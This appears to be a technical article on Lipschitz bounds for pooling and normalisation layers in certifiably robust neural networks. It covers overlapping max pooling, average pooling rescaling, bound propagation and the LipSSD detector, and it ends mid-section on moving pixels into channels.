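# Pooling and normalisation layers with a known Lipschitz constant in certifiably robust networks

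## How a robustness certificate depends on every layer

A certifiably robust neural network is a classifier that comes with a proof, computed for each input, that no change to the input below a certain size can alter its prediction. One way to get this proof is to build the network from layers that limit how much the output can change when the input changes. Much of the research on this approach concerns layers with learned weights, but the proof must also account for the pooling and normalisation layers in practical image networks. Pooling layers shrink an image by summarising small windows of it, and normalisation layers rescale the signal to keep training stable.

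Proof is needed because attackers can compute adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, often too small to see, designed to make a network err. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a decade in which researchers proposed defences and showed that they worked against known attacks, but stronger or better-tuned attacks then weakened them. A certificate avoids that cycle because it covers every perturbation up to a stated size, including those never tested.

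### From a margin to a radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the largest factor by which F can magnify the distance between two inputs. Formally, it is the smallest L for which ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. Its value depends on the norm used to measure distance. The usual choice is the Euclidean or ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, and all constants below refer to it unless another norm is named. The main alternative is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute value among a vector's entries. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its constant is at most 1, which means it never magnifies a distance.

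A classifier turns an input into a list of scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest. The gap between the highest score and the second highest is the margin. Suppose the scores have Lipschitz constant L and someone adds a perturbation δ to the input. Let a be the amount by which the winning score falls and b the amount by which some rival's score rises. Both are entries in the vector of score changes, and that vector has length at most L‖δ‖, so

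a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖².

The gap between the two classes closes by a + b. For a given value of a² + b², this sum is largest when a and b are equal, and it then comes to √2 · √(a² + b²). The gap therefore closes by at most √2 L‖δ‖, and the prediction stands as long as

‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With a margin of 1 and L = 1, it is 1/√2, or about 0.707. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this form of the formula in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, and Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) extended the proof to every ℓp norm in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*. In ℓ∞ the √2 becomes 2, because one score can fall by L‖δ‖ while another rises by the same amount. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) use the same ℓ∞ radius, margin / (2L), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*.

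Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that is often tighter. If the last layer is linear, the length of the difference between two classes' weight vectors limits how fast the difference between their scores can change with that layer's input. One can therefore replace √2 L with this length times the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers combined.

A large margin alone does not show that a network is robust. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one photograph for two networks. For a standard 56-layer residual network, the margin is 10.2 at the photograph and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the certified radius is about 0.24, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

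A certificate does not show that a prediction is correct, because a network can assign the same wrong class to every input in the certified ball. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen size.

### Constants multiply

Computing L exactly for a whole network is NP-hard, but the certificate needs only an upper bound, which in practice comes from the individual layers. If g magnifies distances by at most L₁ and f by at most L₂, then f applied after g magnifies them by at most L₁L₂. A network is a chain of layers, so the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on L.

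The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer, whether fully connected or convolutional, is the largest singular value of the matrix it represents. Adding a bias doesn't change the constant, since it shifts the output by the same amount for every input. The activation functions between linear layers usually act on each value separately. The table lists the common ones and the other operations that a certificate has to cover.

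| Component | Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | largest singular value |
| ReLU (negative values become zero), tanh, softplus | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU, ELU with parameter α | the larger of 1 and \|α\| |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 |
| Softmax | 1/2 |
| Swish | about 1.1 |
| GELU | about 1.13 |
| Residual sum x + φ(x) | at most 1 + the constant of φ |
| Two functions side by side | at most √(L₁² + L₂²) |
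| Flattening a grid into a vector | 1 |

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), gives the values for sigmoid and softmax, correcting earlier papers that had put both at 1. That mistake was harmless, because too high a constant only makes the radius smaller. Treating GELU as 1-Lipschitz would make the radius too large, because its constant is 1.13, which compounds to about 11.5 over twenty layers.

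The Lipschitz bound grows even faster with residual blocks, which add their input back to their output. If a block's own function is 1-Lipschitz, the sum has a bound of 2. Ten such blocks have a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a margin of 1 gives a radius below 0.001. Halving each sum brings the bound back to 1, and some residual layers are built to be exactly 1-Lipschitz. Flattening doesn't change the bound because it only reorders the values, and a vector's length doesn't depend on the order of its entries.

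The product can be far too large, because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Tsuzuku and colleagues tested this on a small network of two convolutional and two fully connected layers. After ordinary training, the computed bound was 39.9 times the steepest slope they could find by sampling. Sampling can miss the steepest point, so the true ratio may be smaller. They then trained the same network with √2 cL added to the score of every wrong class, where c is the radius they wanted, so that the right class had to win by a sufficient margin. The ratio fell to 1.42, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. Most later work limits every layer's constant to at most 1, so that L = 1 by construction.

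### Windows that share inputs

Each output of a pooling layer depends only on its own window of the input, and windows may overlap. Let the sharing count m be the largest number of windows that contain the same input value. If each output is a 1-Lipschitz function of its window, the whole layer is √m-Lipschitz in ℓ2.

To prove it, take two inputs x and y. Output i changes by at most the length of x − y restricted to window i. Squaring this and adding over all outputs gives

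‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ Σᵢ Σ_{j in window i} (xⱼ − yⱼ)².

On the right, the term (xⱼ − yⱼ)² appears once for every window that contains position j, so at most m times. The double sum is therefore at most m‖x − y‖², and taking square roots gives the factor √m. If each output has Lipschitz constant c instead of 1, the bound becomes c√m.

In ℓ∞, overlap between windows does not matter. If each output is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ on its window, it can change by no more than the largest change in that window, which is at most the largest change anywhere in the input, so the whole layer is 1-Lipschitz. An output that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 may not meet this condition. For example, (a + b)/√2 is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, but raising both a and b by 1 raises it by about 1.41.

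A window k pixels wide that moves s pixels at a time covers any pixel at most ⌈k/s⌉ times along each axis (the brackets mean rounding up), so m = ⌈k/s⌉² on an image much larger than the window. Windows of 2×2 that move two pixels at a time never overlap, so m = 1 and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. Windows of 3×3 that move two pixels at a time give m = 4 and a bound of 2. An earlier bound by Cisse and colleagues used the number of positions in the window and ignored the step, so it gives the non-overlapping 2×2 layer a bound of 2 instead of 1.

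The rule also applies to convolutions, whose windows also overlap. A common shortcut reshapes the convolution's kernel into a matrix and scales that matrix so that its largest singular value is 1. This doesn't guarantee that the convolution itself has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues show that the constant can still be as high as √m, which is 3 for a 3×3 kernel moving one pixel at a time.

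### Why gradients should keep their length

Keeping every layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1 makes a certificate valid, but not necessarily large. During training, backpropagation passes the gradient of the loss backwards through the network and multiplies it at each layer by the transpose of the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. A 1-Lipschitz layer cannot lengthen the gradient and will usually shorten it. If each of twenty layers preserves 90% of the gradient's length, about 12% remains after all twenty.

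Shrinking gradients slow training and also reduce the certified radius. The layer Jacobians multiplied in backpropagation also determine how fast the network's scores change with its input, so when gradients shrink, the scores change more slowly than a Lipschitz constant of 1 allows. The margin is then smaller than it could have been, but the certificate still divides it by L = 1.

A layer with Jacobian J is gradient norm preserving if ‖Jᵀg‖ = ‖g‖ for every vector g. This holds exactly when the rows of J are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and all are perpendicular to one another. If the layer has as many outputs as inputs, J is an orthogonal matrix. If it has fewer outputs than inputs, J has fewer rows than columns and the layer discards some directions of the input, but the rows can still be orthonormal. Pooling layers can therefore be gradient norm preserving too.

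*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves a limit on networks with a single output, weight matrices of norm at most 1, and activations that are 1-Lipschitz, monotonic and applied to each value separately. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function, so it cannot represent even the absolute value. ReLU, for example, blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative. It therefore preserves the gradient's length only where every input that affects the output is positive, and there it acts as the identity. The paper instead proposes GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups. Its Jacobian only permutes entries, so it preserves the gradient's length while remaining nonlinear.

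Functions with slope 1 matter here because the distance to the decision boundary has slope 1, and no certified radius can exceed that distance. Signed distance classifiers are designed to output this distance directly.

Li and colleagues extended the approach to convolutional networks by constraining each convolution to be orthogonal. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their larger network reached 72.16% accuracy, and 58.26% certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255, about 0.14. The same architecture with convolutions only scaled to norm 1 reached 67.51% and 53.64%. In a layer they inspected, many of the scaled convolution's singular values fell to zero during training, while all of the orthogonal convolution's stayed at 1. Since only the convolutions differed, this is fairly direct evidence that preserving length helps. The approach also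 limited the architecture, so they left out residual connections and batch normalisation, and replaced ordinary pooling.

Gradient norm preservation may not always be desirable or necessary. Tsuzuku and colleagues argue that forcing all singular values of a weight matrix towards 1 stops a network from discarding features it does not need, which may themselves be a source of adversarial examples. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation Theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded, closed region, even with ReLU. The obstacle that Anil and colleagues found therefore applies to plain stacks of constrained matrices and element-wise activations, and is not caused by ReLU alone. Brau and colleagues note that nobody has yet settled the case of several outputs, which includes classifiers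 with many classes.

### What one layer can do to the certificate

The worst outcome is a false certificate. Suppose every layer of a network is 1-Lipschitz except a pooling layer with constant 2, and the designer forgets to count it. At a margin of 1, the program reports a radius of 0.707, but the correct constant gives only 0.354. A perturbation between those two sizes may flip the prediction, and the program's output doesn't reveal the error.

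Errors like this have appeared in published code. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo, a method for training certified classifiers. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples inside that radius for far more images than would be possible if the certificates were correct. Even a correctly written program can certify too large a radius if it estimates a layer's Lipschitz constant by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small. Tsuzuku and colleagues guard against this by adding an error term. They calculate that with 128 random starting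 vectors, the result fails to be an upper bound with probability below 10⁻¹².

A layer with a Lipschitz constant below 1 keeps the certificate valid but can weaken it. If the layer shrinks all distances equally, the designer can correct for this. For example, a layer that halves every distance also halves the margin, but entering its constant as 1/2 restores the original radius. Uneven shrinkage is harder to correct. A layer that preserves length in one direction and nearly erases it in the others still has a constant of 1, so adjusting the constant cannot recover the part of the margin that depended on those other directions.

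If a layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, the product is infinite and the certified radius is zero. This is true of standard attention, the core of transformer networks, and of layer normalisation without a safeguard against division by tiny numbers. A finite constant is just as useless for certification if nobody has found an upper bound for it.

### Normalising weights and normalising activations

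The word "normalisation" covers two operations with very different effects on these bounds. One of them, spectral normalisation, divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value. After training, the layer is a fixed linear map with Lipschitz constant 1. Anil and colleagues point out that this limits only the largest singular value, so the layer may still shrink gradients. The bound is sound as long as the singular value is accurate.

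Batch normalisation and layer normalisation divide activations, the values passing through the network, by a measure of their spread, which magnifies them when the spread is small. These layers can also undo a constraint on the weights before them. Halving a weight matrix halves the spread of its outputs, so dividing by that spread restores the old signal almost exactly. Tsuzuku and colleagues raise this problem with Parseval networks, which push weight matrices towards orthogonality, because the networks contained batch normalisation but the bound on their Lipschitz constant left it out.

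## Max pooling and overlapping windows

A max pooling layer moves a window across each channel of an image and keeps the largest value at each position. In ℓ2, this layer is 1-Lipschitz only if the windows do not overlap, although it is usually described as 1-Lipschitz without that condition. For a k×k window that moves s pixels at a time (a stride of s), the constant is ⌈k/s⌉. Overlap is common. Many residual networks have a 3×3 max pool with stride 2 after their first convolution, which gives a constant of 2.

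### From one maximum to a whole layer

If x and y are two possible inputs to a single window, and x has the larger maximum, at position j, then max x − max y ≤ xⱼ − yⱼ, because max y is at least yⱼ. The maximum therefore never changes by more than the largest change among its inputs, which is at most the length of x − y. So a single maximum is 1-Lipschitz, and the sharing-count rule bounds the layer's Lipschitz constant by √m, which is ⌈k/s⌉.

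Changing a single pixel shows that this bound is exact. If a pixel that belongs to m windows rises from 0 to t in an image of zeros, it becomes the largest value in all of them, so m outputs also rise from 0 to t. The input moves a distance t, and the output moves a distance √(m·t²) = t√m.

The same argument works in any ℓp norm, with pth powers in place of squares, and gives a Lipschitz bound of m^(1/p). Overlap therefore multiplies the bound by m in ℓ1, which adds up absolute changes, and leaves it unchanged in ℓ∞.

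| Window and stride | m | ℓ1 constant | ℓ2 constant | ℓ∞ constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2, stride 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3×3, stride 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3×3, stride 1 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| One window over the whole image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some later experiments use a maximum over separate pairs of channels as a baseline. This maximum has m = 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 in every norm.

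A small classifier shows the effect of forgetting the overlap factor. It applies a 3×3 max pool with stride 1, then computes u, the sum of the nine outputs whose windows contain one chosen pixel, divided by 3. This second step is 1-Lipschitz because its nine weights are each 1/3. The two class scores are 1 − u/√2 and u/√2, and computing them from u is also a 1-Lipschitz step. A designer who assumes that the pool is 1-Lipschitz sets L = 1 and, from a blank image's margin of 1, certifies a radius of 0.707.

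Raising the chosen pixel by t changes all nine outputs to t and u to 3t, so the margin falls to 1 − 3√2·t. The margin reaches zero at t = 1/(3√2) ≈ 0.236, a third of the certified radius, and any larger t flips the prediction. With the correct L = 3, the formula gives exactly this distance.

### How published statements differ

Tsuzuku and colleagues give the constant and its condition, using the same argument as above. They also account for small images when counting the windows that share a pixel. Along an axis of padded length h, a window of width k has only h − k + 1 positions, so at most ⌈min(k, h − k + 1)/s⌉ windows share a pixel. A 3×3 window with stride 1 on a 4×4 feature map therefore has a constant of 2 rather than 3. This can matter late in a network, where feature maps are small.

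*Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2021) instead calls max pooling 1-Lipschitz "by definition". It justifies this with the inequality ‖max(X₁) − max(X₂)‖ ≤ ‖X₁ − X₂‖, which is correct for one window but does not cover several windows that share pixels. The paper's summary of constants lists max pooling as 1 regardless of window or stride, although the entry for average pooling includes the overlap factor ⌈k/s⌉. Using this constant for max pooling in a network with overlapping windows gives false certificates. The paper's own experiments were unaffected because its networks pool 2×2 windows and halve the image each time, so the windows don't overlap, and only the comparison networks used max pooling.

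Replacing the largest sharing count with the average does not work either. Serrurier and colleagues use an average count to normalise convolutions, and they state that it does not give a strict upper bound. For a 3×3 max pool with stride 2, a quarter of the pixels belong to four windows, half belong to two, and a quarter belong to one. The average is 9/4, which would give a bound of √(9/4) = 1.5, but raising a pixel that belongs to four windows can move the output twice as far as the input.

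### What the maximum passes back

Each output of a max pool equals the largest input in its window. Where there is no tie, each row of the Jacobian has a single 1, in that input's position, and zeros elsewhere. During training, the layer then passes each output's gradient to the largest input in the window and none to the others.

If the windows do not overlap, each pixel can be the maximum of at most one window. The rows of the Jacobian are then orthonormal, so the layer is gradient norm preserving by the definition given earlier. An ordinary 2×2 max pool therefore does not need replacing to preserve the gradient's length. Three of every four pixels receive no gradient, but any layer that turns four values into one must ignore three directions. Max pooling differs in that the ignored directions are individual pixels, and changing one of these pixels has no effect until its value exceeds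 the current maximum.

When windows overlap, a pixel that is the maximum in several of them receives the sum of their gradients. If it is the maximum in nine windows and each passes back a gradient of 1, it receives 9. The incoming gradient had length √9 = 3, so the layer has tripled its length. If the nine gradients have mixed signs, they can cancel to zero.

The Jacobian also gives the layer's local Lipschitz constant around a particular image, which is the square root of the largest number of windows that have the same pixel as their maximum. For a 3×3 pool with stride 1, this local constant reaches 3 only if some pixel is the largest in the 5×5 patch around it. On an image that brightens steadily towards the lower right, the maximum of every window is its lower-right corner, so each pixel is the maximum of at most one window and the local constant is 1. The global constant of 3 is exact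 over all images, but it overestimates how much the layer stretches distances around many of them.

### One overlapping pool in an object detector

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lipschitz-constrained version of SSD, the Single Shot MultiBox Detector, which finds objects in an image and returns a box and class scores for each. This version uses orthogonal convolutions, GroupSort instead of ReLU, and ℓ2-norm pooling instead of most of the max pooling. ℓ2-norm pooling outputs the square root of the sum of squares in each window. The network still has one max pooling layer with overlapping windows (3×3, stride 1), near the end of the part that extracts features.

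The overlapping max pooling was kept partly to stay faithful to the original SSD, and partly because ℓ2-norm pooling preserves gradient length only if the windows do not overlap. Switching to ℓ2-norm pooling would not have lowered the Lipschitz constant. Raising a single pixel from zero moves nine outputs of ℓ2-norm pooling by the same amount, so that layer would also have a constant of 3.

Lébé and colleagues correctly state the constant as √9 = 3 and remark that it "only rescales" the bound for the network. The rescaled bound is valid, but the certified radius would shrink to a third, as in the small classifier above, and restoring it would take a margin three times as large. The pool itself provides that larger margin only to the extent that the class scores depend on isolated peaks, while the certificate divides by 3 even where the pool stretches no distances.

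This drawback does not affect the paper, because it computes no certificates. Certifying a detector is harder than certifying a classifier because the number of boxes varies, and later steps discard boxes with low scores and boxes that overlap a better one. A certificate would have to cover the positions of the boxes as well as their classes, and LipSSD's final layers for predicting positions have no Lipschitz constraint.

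The researchers measured resistance to known attacks. The scores below are mAP@50, a standard measure of detection quality from 0 to 100 in which a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Pascal VOC has 20 classes of everyday objects, KITTI has road scenes, and LARD has runways seen from approaching aircraft. SLipSSD is a variant that rescales the convolutions' outputs, which improves accuracy but raises the Lipschitz constant.

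| Dataset and attack size (ℓ2) | Detector | No attack | Attack on class scores | Attack on box positions | Attack that hides objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
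| LARD, 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

An attack of size 3, spread evenly over a colour image of 300×300 pixels, changes each value by only about 1.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An attack of this size is enough to destroy the standard detector's performance on Pascal VOC, while LipSSD keeps much of its performance. Without an attack, LipSSD scores 22 points lower than the standard detector on Pascal VOC, 3 points lower on KITTI, and almost the same on LARD. LipSSD also takes about twice as long to train.

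The constraint can also be combined with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. On Pascal VOC, at an attack size of 5, the adversarially trained SLipSSD scored 53.7 under an attack that changes labels, while an ordinary SSD trained the same way scored 38.4. Under the attack on class scores, which was used in training both models, SLipSSD scored 13.2 and the ordinary SSD scored 16.8.

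These are large gains, but a stronger attack could lower every attacked score in the table. They are also weak evidence of the max pool's effect, since the researchers did not train a version without it.

### Linear bounds on a maximum

Max pooling causes a separate difficulty for bound propagation. A Lipschitz constant has to hold for all inputs, whereas bound propagation starts from one input x₀ and one perturbation size ε and computes upper and lower bounds on each value in the network. In the common linear form, the verifier (the program that checks robustness) bounds each value above and below by linear functions of the previous layer's values. It then substitutes these bounds backward, layer by layer, until it has bounds on the class scores that are linear in the input.

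The last step is easy because the largest value of a·x + b within ℓ2 distance ε of x₀ is a·x₀ + b + ε‖a‖. If the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the verifier certifies ε. It repeats this with larger and smaller values of ε to find the largest it can certify.

When a pixel belongs to several windows, the substitution adds up its coefficients with their actual signs, so overlap needs no special factor here. The maximum itself is harder to bound than ReLU, which depends on one number and needs only a line above and a line below. A maximum over a 2×2 window depends on four numbers, so its linear bounds are planes over a four-dimensional box.

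Such planes are loose even with two inputs. Let x₁ and x₂ each range from 0 to 1. Any plane above max(x₁, x₂) must be at least 1 at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). The centre of the square is halfway between those corners, so the plane must be at least 1 there too, but the true maximum at the centre is 0.5.

The choice of plane still matters. Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022) introduced Ti-Lin in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*. Ti-Lin picks the planes that leave the smallest volume between the upper and lower bounds. They proved that this amounts to making the upper plane as low as possible, and the lower plane as high as possible, at the centre of the box. In the example with two inputs, the constant plane 1 and the plane x₁ + x₂ both equal 1 at the centre, so this criterion rates them equally. Yet x₁ + x₂ rises to 2 at the corner (1,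 1), where the true maximum is 1, and that error may carry into later layers.

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, address this with MaxLin, which keeps the highest value of the upper plane as low as possible. Let each input xₖ range from lₖ to uₖ, let i be the input with the highest upper limit, and let uⱼ be the second-highest upper limit. There are two cases:

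- If lᵢ ≥ uⱼ, input i always wins, and the maximum is exactly xᵢ.
- Otherwise the upper bound is uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ), which climbs from uⱼ to uᵢ as xᵢ crosses its range.

The lower bound is the input whose range has the highest midpoint. Suppose x₁ lies between 0 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The upper bound is then 2 + x₁/2 and the lower bound is x₁. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the bounds are 1 and 2.5, and the true maximum is 2.

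Max pooling usually follows an activation function, and the plane that is tightest for the pooling layer alone may not be tightest for the two layers together. Xiao, Ma and colleagues proved that MaxLin's upper bound gives the smallest volume for ReLU and max pooling combined if the verifier uses the standard upper line for ReLU.

They then compared MaxLin with Ti-Lin and the original bounds of CNN-Cert, an earlier verifier. All three ran in the same framework and differed only in how they bounded the maximum, so the differences in their results come from how loosely each one bounds it. The table gives the average perturbation size each could certify over ten test images per network.

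| Network | Norm | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.0129 | 0.0182 | 0.0271 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | ℓ2 | 0.0516 | 0.0736 | 0.0999 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | ℓ2 | 0.0054 | 0.0071 | 0.0084 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | ℓ2 | 0.0058 | 0.0094 | 0.0096 |

The first row shows MaxLin's best result, an improvement of 111% over CNN-Cert and 49% over Ti-Lin. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the gain over Ti-Lin was only about 2%. In a second framework, MaxLin certified up to 62% more than the verifier DeepPoly. Against 3DCertify, which searches through a set of candidate planes, MaxLin usually gained 1% to 6%, though it gained 40% on one network and lost 1.4% on another. It ran up to five times as fast as 3DCertify.

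Better planes can thus double a certified radius without changing the network. The radii are still small, though. The radius of 0.0084 on CIFAR-10 is about a seventeenth of the 36/255 at which Li and colleagues reported certified robust accuracy, but they designed their networks for certification.

Some verifiers avoid these planes. Marabou, for instance, handles max pooling exactly in ReLU networks, but it cannot handle activations such as sigmoid or tanh. Other verifiers bound several neurons jointly, which gives tighter bounds, but the number of constraints can grow exponentially.

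### Analysing convolution and pooling together

The constant of 3 can also be too high when the pool is combined with other layers. For example, a convolution that replaces each pixel with the mean of its 3×3 neighbourhood might be followed by a 3×3 max pool with stride 1. The blur has a constant of 1, since it leaves a uniform brightening unchanged, and the pool has a constant of 3, so their product is 3. This product is too high for the pair because the pool stretches isolated peaks the most, and the blur flattens them.

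Treating the two layers as one operation gives a better bound. Each output is the largest of nine means, each over nine values. Each mean has constant 1/3, so the output has a constant of at most 1/3. Each output depends on a 5×5 patch, and a pixel belongs to at most 25 such patches. The sharing-count rule therefore gives a bound of (1/3)·√25 ≈ 1.67, little more than half the product of the two layers' separate bounds.

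Such arguments by hand work only for simple filters. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2022), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*, automate the joint analysis with semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation whose constraints require a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. For every layer, including average and max pooling, they write an inequality that holds for any two inputs. If Δ is the change in the layer's input and Δ′ the change in its output, it has the form

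Δ′ᵀQΔ′ + 2Δ′ᵀSΔ + ΔᵀRΔ ≥ 0,

where Q, S and R are matrices. The choice Q = −I, S = 0 and R = L²I, with I the identity matrix, is just the statement that the layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. Other choices can set different limits in different directions, which a single constant cannot do.

The program then finds the smallest γ for which, for all possible changes, γ² times the squared change in the network's input, minus the squared change in its output, is at least the sum of the layers' expressions. That sum is never negative, so the output changes by at most γ times the change in the input. The solver chooses the matrices for all layers together, so the bound does not depend on assuming that each layer's worst direction lines up with the next layer's.

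This first version covers one-dimensional signals, such as medical recordings or audio, and assumes that pooling windows do not overlap, though Pauli and colleagues say it can be extended. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024), by the same three researchers, extends the method to images and adds residual layers and GroupSort. Its bounds for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks are much lower than the product of the layers' norms.

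The drawback of semidefinite methods is the amount of computation they need, and Pauli and colleagues describe scaling them to deep modern networks as an open problem. A network like LipSSD, whose only constrained layer with a constant above 1 is a max pool, would be a natural candidate for this analysis, which could show how much of the factor of 3 remains when the pool is analysed together with the neighbouring convolutions.

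## Average pooling and norm-preserving ways to shrink an image

An average pooling layer replaces each window of an image with the mean of its values. Its weakness, the opposite of max pooling's, is that it usually shrinks distances. A designer who treats it as 1-Lipschitz therefore gets a valid certificate, but one smaller than the network's actual robustness would justify. Other layers can shrink an image without this loss, but they need more channels, parameters or computing time.

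### The constant of an average

The mean of a k×k window is a weighted sum of k² values, each with weight 1/k². The Lipschitz constant of a weighted sum is the length of its weight vector, here √(k² · 1/k⁴) = 1/k. The sharing-count rule then bounds the whole layer's constant by √m/k, or ⌈k/s⌉/k for stride s. Serrurier and colleagues reach the same bound by treating the layer as a convolution whose kernel entries all equal 1/k².

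Average pooling over k×k windows that don't overlap has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/k. Raising all n pixels of an image by t moves the input a distance of t√n. The output has only n/k² pixels, each of which also rises by t, so it moves a distance of t√n/k.

When windows overlap, the bound can be slightly too high. For 3×3 windows with stride 2, it gives 2/3, but the true constant is 5/9. A change to the image reaches this constant when it raises each pixel in proportion to the number of windows that contain it. The table gives exact constants for images whose edges wrap around, before and after multiplying the output by k, a correction discussed below.

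| Window and stride | Bound ⌈k/s⌉/k | Exact constant | Exact constant after multiplying by k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2, stride 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3×3, stride 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3×3, stride 2 | 2/3 | 5/9 | 5/3 |
| 3×3, stride 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One 8×8 window | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |

Since ⌈k/s⌉ is never larger than k, the bound never exceeds 1, and treating the layer as 1-Lipschitz cannot produce a false certificate. This assumes that the sum over every window is divided by k². Some implementations instead divide the sum over a border window by the number of real pixels in it, excluding padding. This gives those pixels more weight, and the constant can exceed 1. For a 3×3 window with stride 1 on a 3×3 image, it is about 1.06.

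Average pooling has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in ℓ∞ for any window and stride, as long as every window lies inside the image, so there is no shrinkage to correct. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a mean changes by at most the largest change among its inputs, and by exactly that much if they all change by the same amount.

### The price of counting 1/8 as 1

Many classifiers end by averaging each channel over its whole feature map. For an 8×8 map, this layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1/8. If the other layers are 1-Lipschitz and the final margin is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354 with L = 1 and 2.83 with L = 1/8. Both radii are valid for the same network.

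Better training cannot close this gap while the program uses L = 1. If the network correctly classifies two images from different classes, a distance d apart, their score vectors differ by at most d/8. The first image's class leads the second's at the first image and trails it at the second, so the two margins add up to at most √2 · d/8. Dividing by √2 shows that the two certified radii add up to at most d/8, although the distance between the images would allow a sum of up to d.

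The gradient shrinks by the same factor. Each of the 64 pixels receives 1/64 of the output's gradient, so the gradient across all 64 has a norm of √64/64 = 1/8 of the original. Averaging in stages doesn't reduce the shrinkage. Five successive 2×2 averages reduce a 32×32 map to a single pixel with a Lipschitz constant of (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, the same as one average over the whole map.

### Rescaling the average

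The simplest fix is to multiply the average by k, so that each output is the sum of its window divided by k. Each row of the Jacobian then has k² entries of 1/k, so its length is 1. If the windows don't overlap, the rows are also perpendicular, as in max pooling, so the layer is gradient norm preserving.

This follows from a more general result that Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) prove in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*. If a convolution's stride equals its kernel size and its kernel, reshaped into a matrix, has orthonormal rows, then the matrix of the whole convolution does too. Rescaled averaging is the case where the reshaped kernel is a single row with every entry 1/k.

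Rescaling restores the length of the component that average pooling keeps, but not the information it discards. A 2×2 window with values 5, 5, 5, 5 has length 10, and its rescaled average is also 10. A window with values 5, −5, 5, −5 has the same length, but its rescaled average is 0. The layer keeps only the overall brightness of each window, which is one of the four independent directions in which its pixels can vary. If two classes differ only in fine texture within the windows, they are identical after pooling, and no choice of constant will recover a margin between them.

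Plain average pooling is 1-Lipschitz even when windows overlap. After rescaling by k, each output is still 1-Lipschitz, but overlap can raise the layer's constant to as much as ⌈k/s⌉. For 3×3 windows with stride 1, raising every pixel by t raises every output by 9t/3 = 3t, so treating the layer as 1-Lipschitz makes the certified radius three times as large as it should be. The largest factor allowed by the sharing-count rule is k/⌈k/s⌉, which is 3/2 for 3×3 windows with stride 2, and 1 (no rescaling) with stride 1. For an ℓ∞ certificate, the average should keep its original scale even without overlap, because multiplying by k raises its ℓ∞ constant to k.

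### Moving pixels into channels

Rearrangement shrinks the height and width of an image without discarding any values. It splits each channel into 2×2 blocks and sends the four pixels of each block to four separate channels. Applied twice, it turns a 32×32 image with three channels into a 16×16 image with 12 channels, then an 8×8 image with 48, all with 3,072 values.

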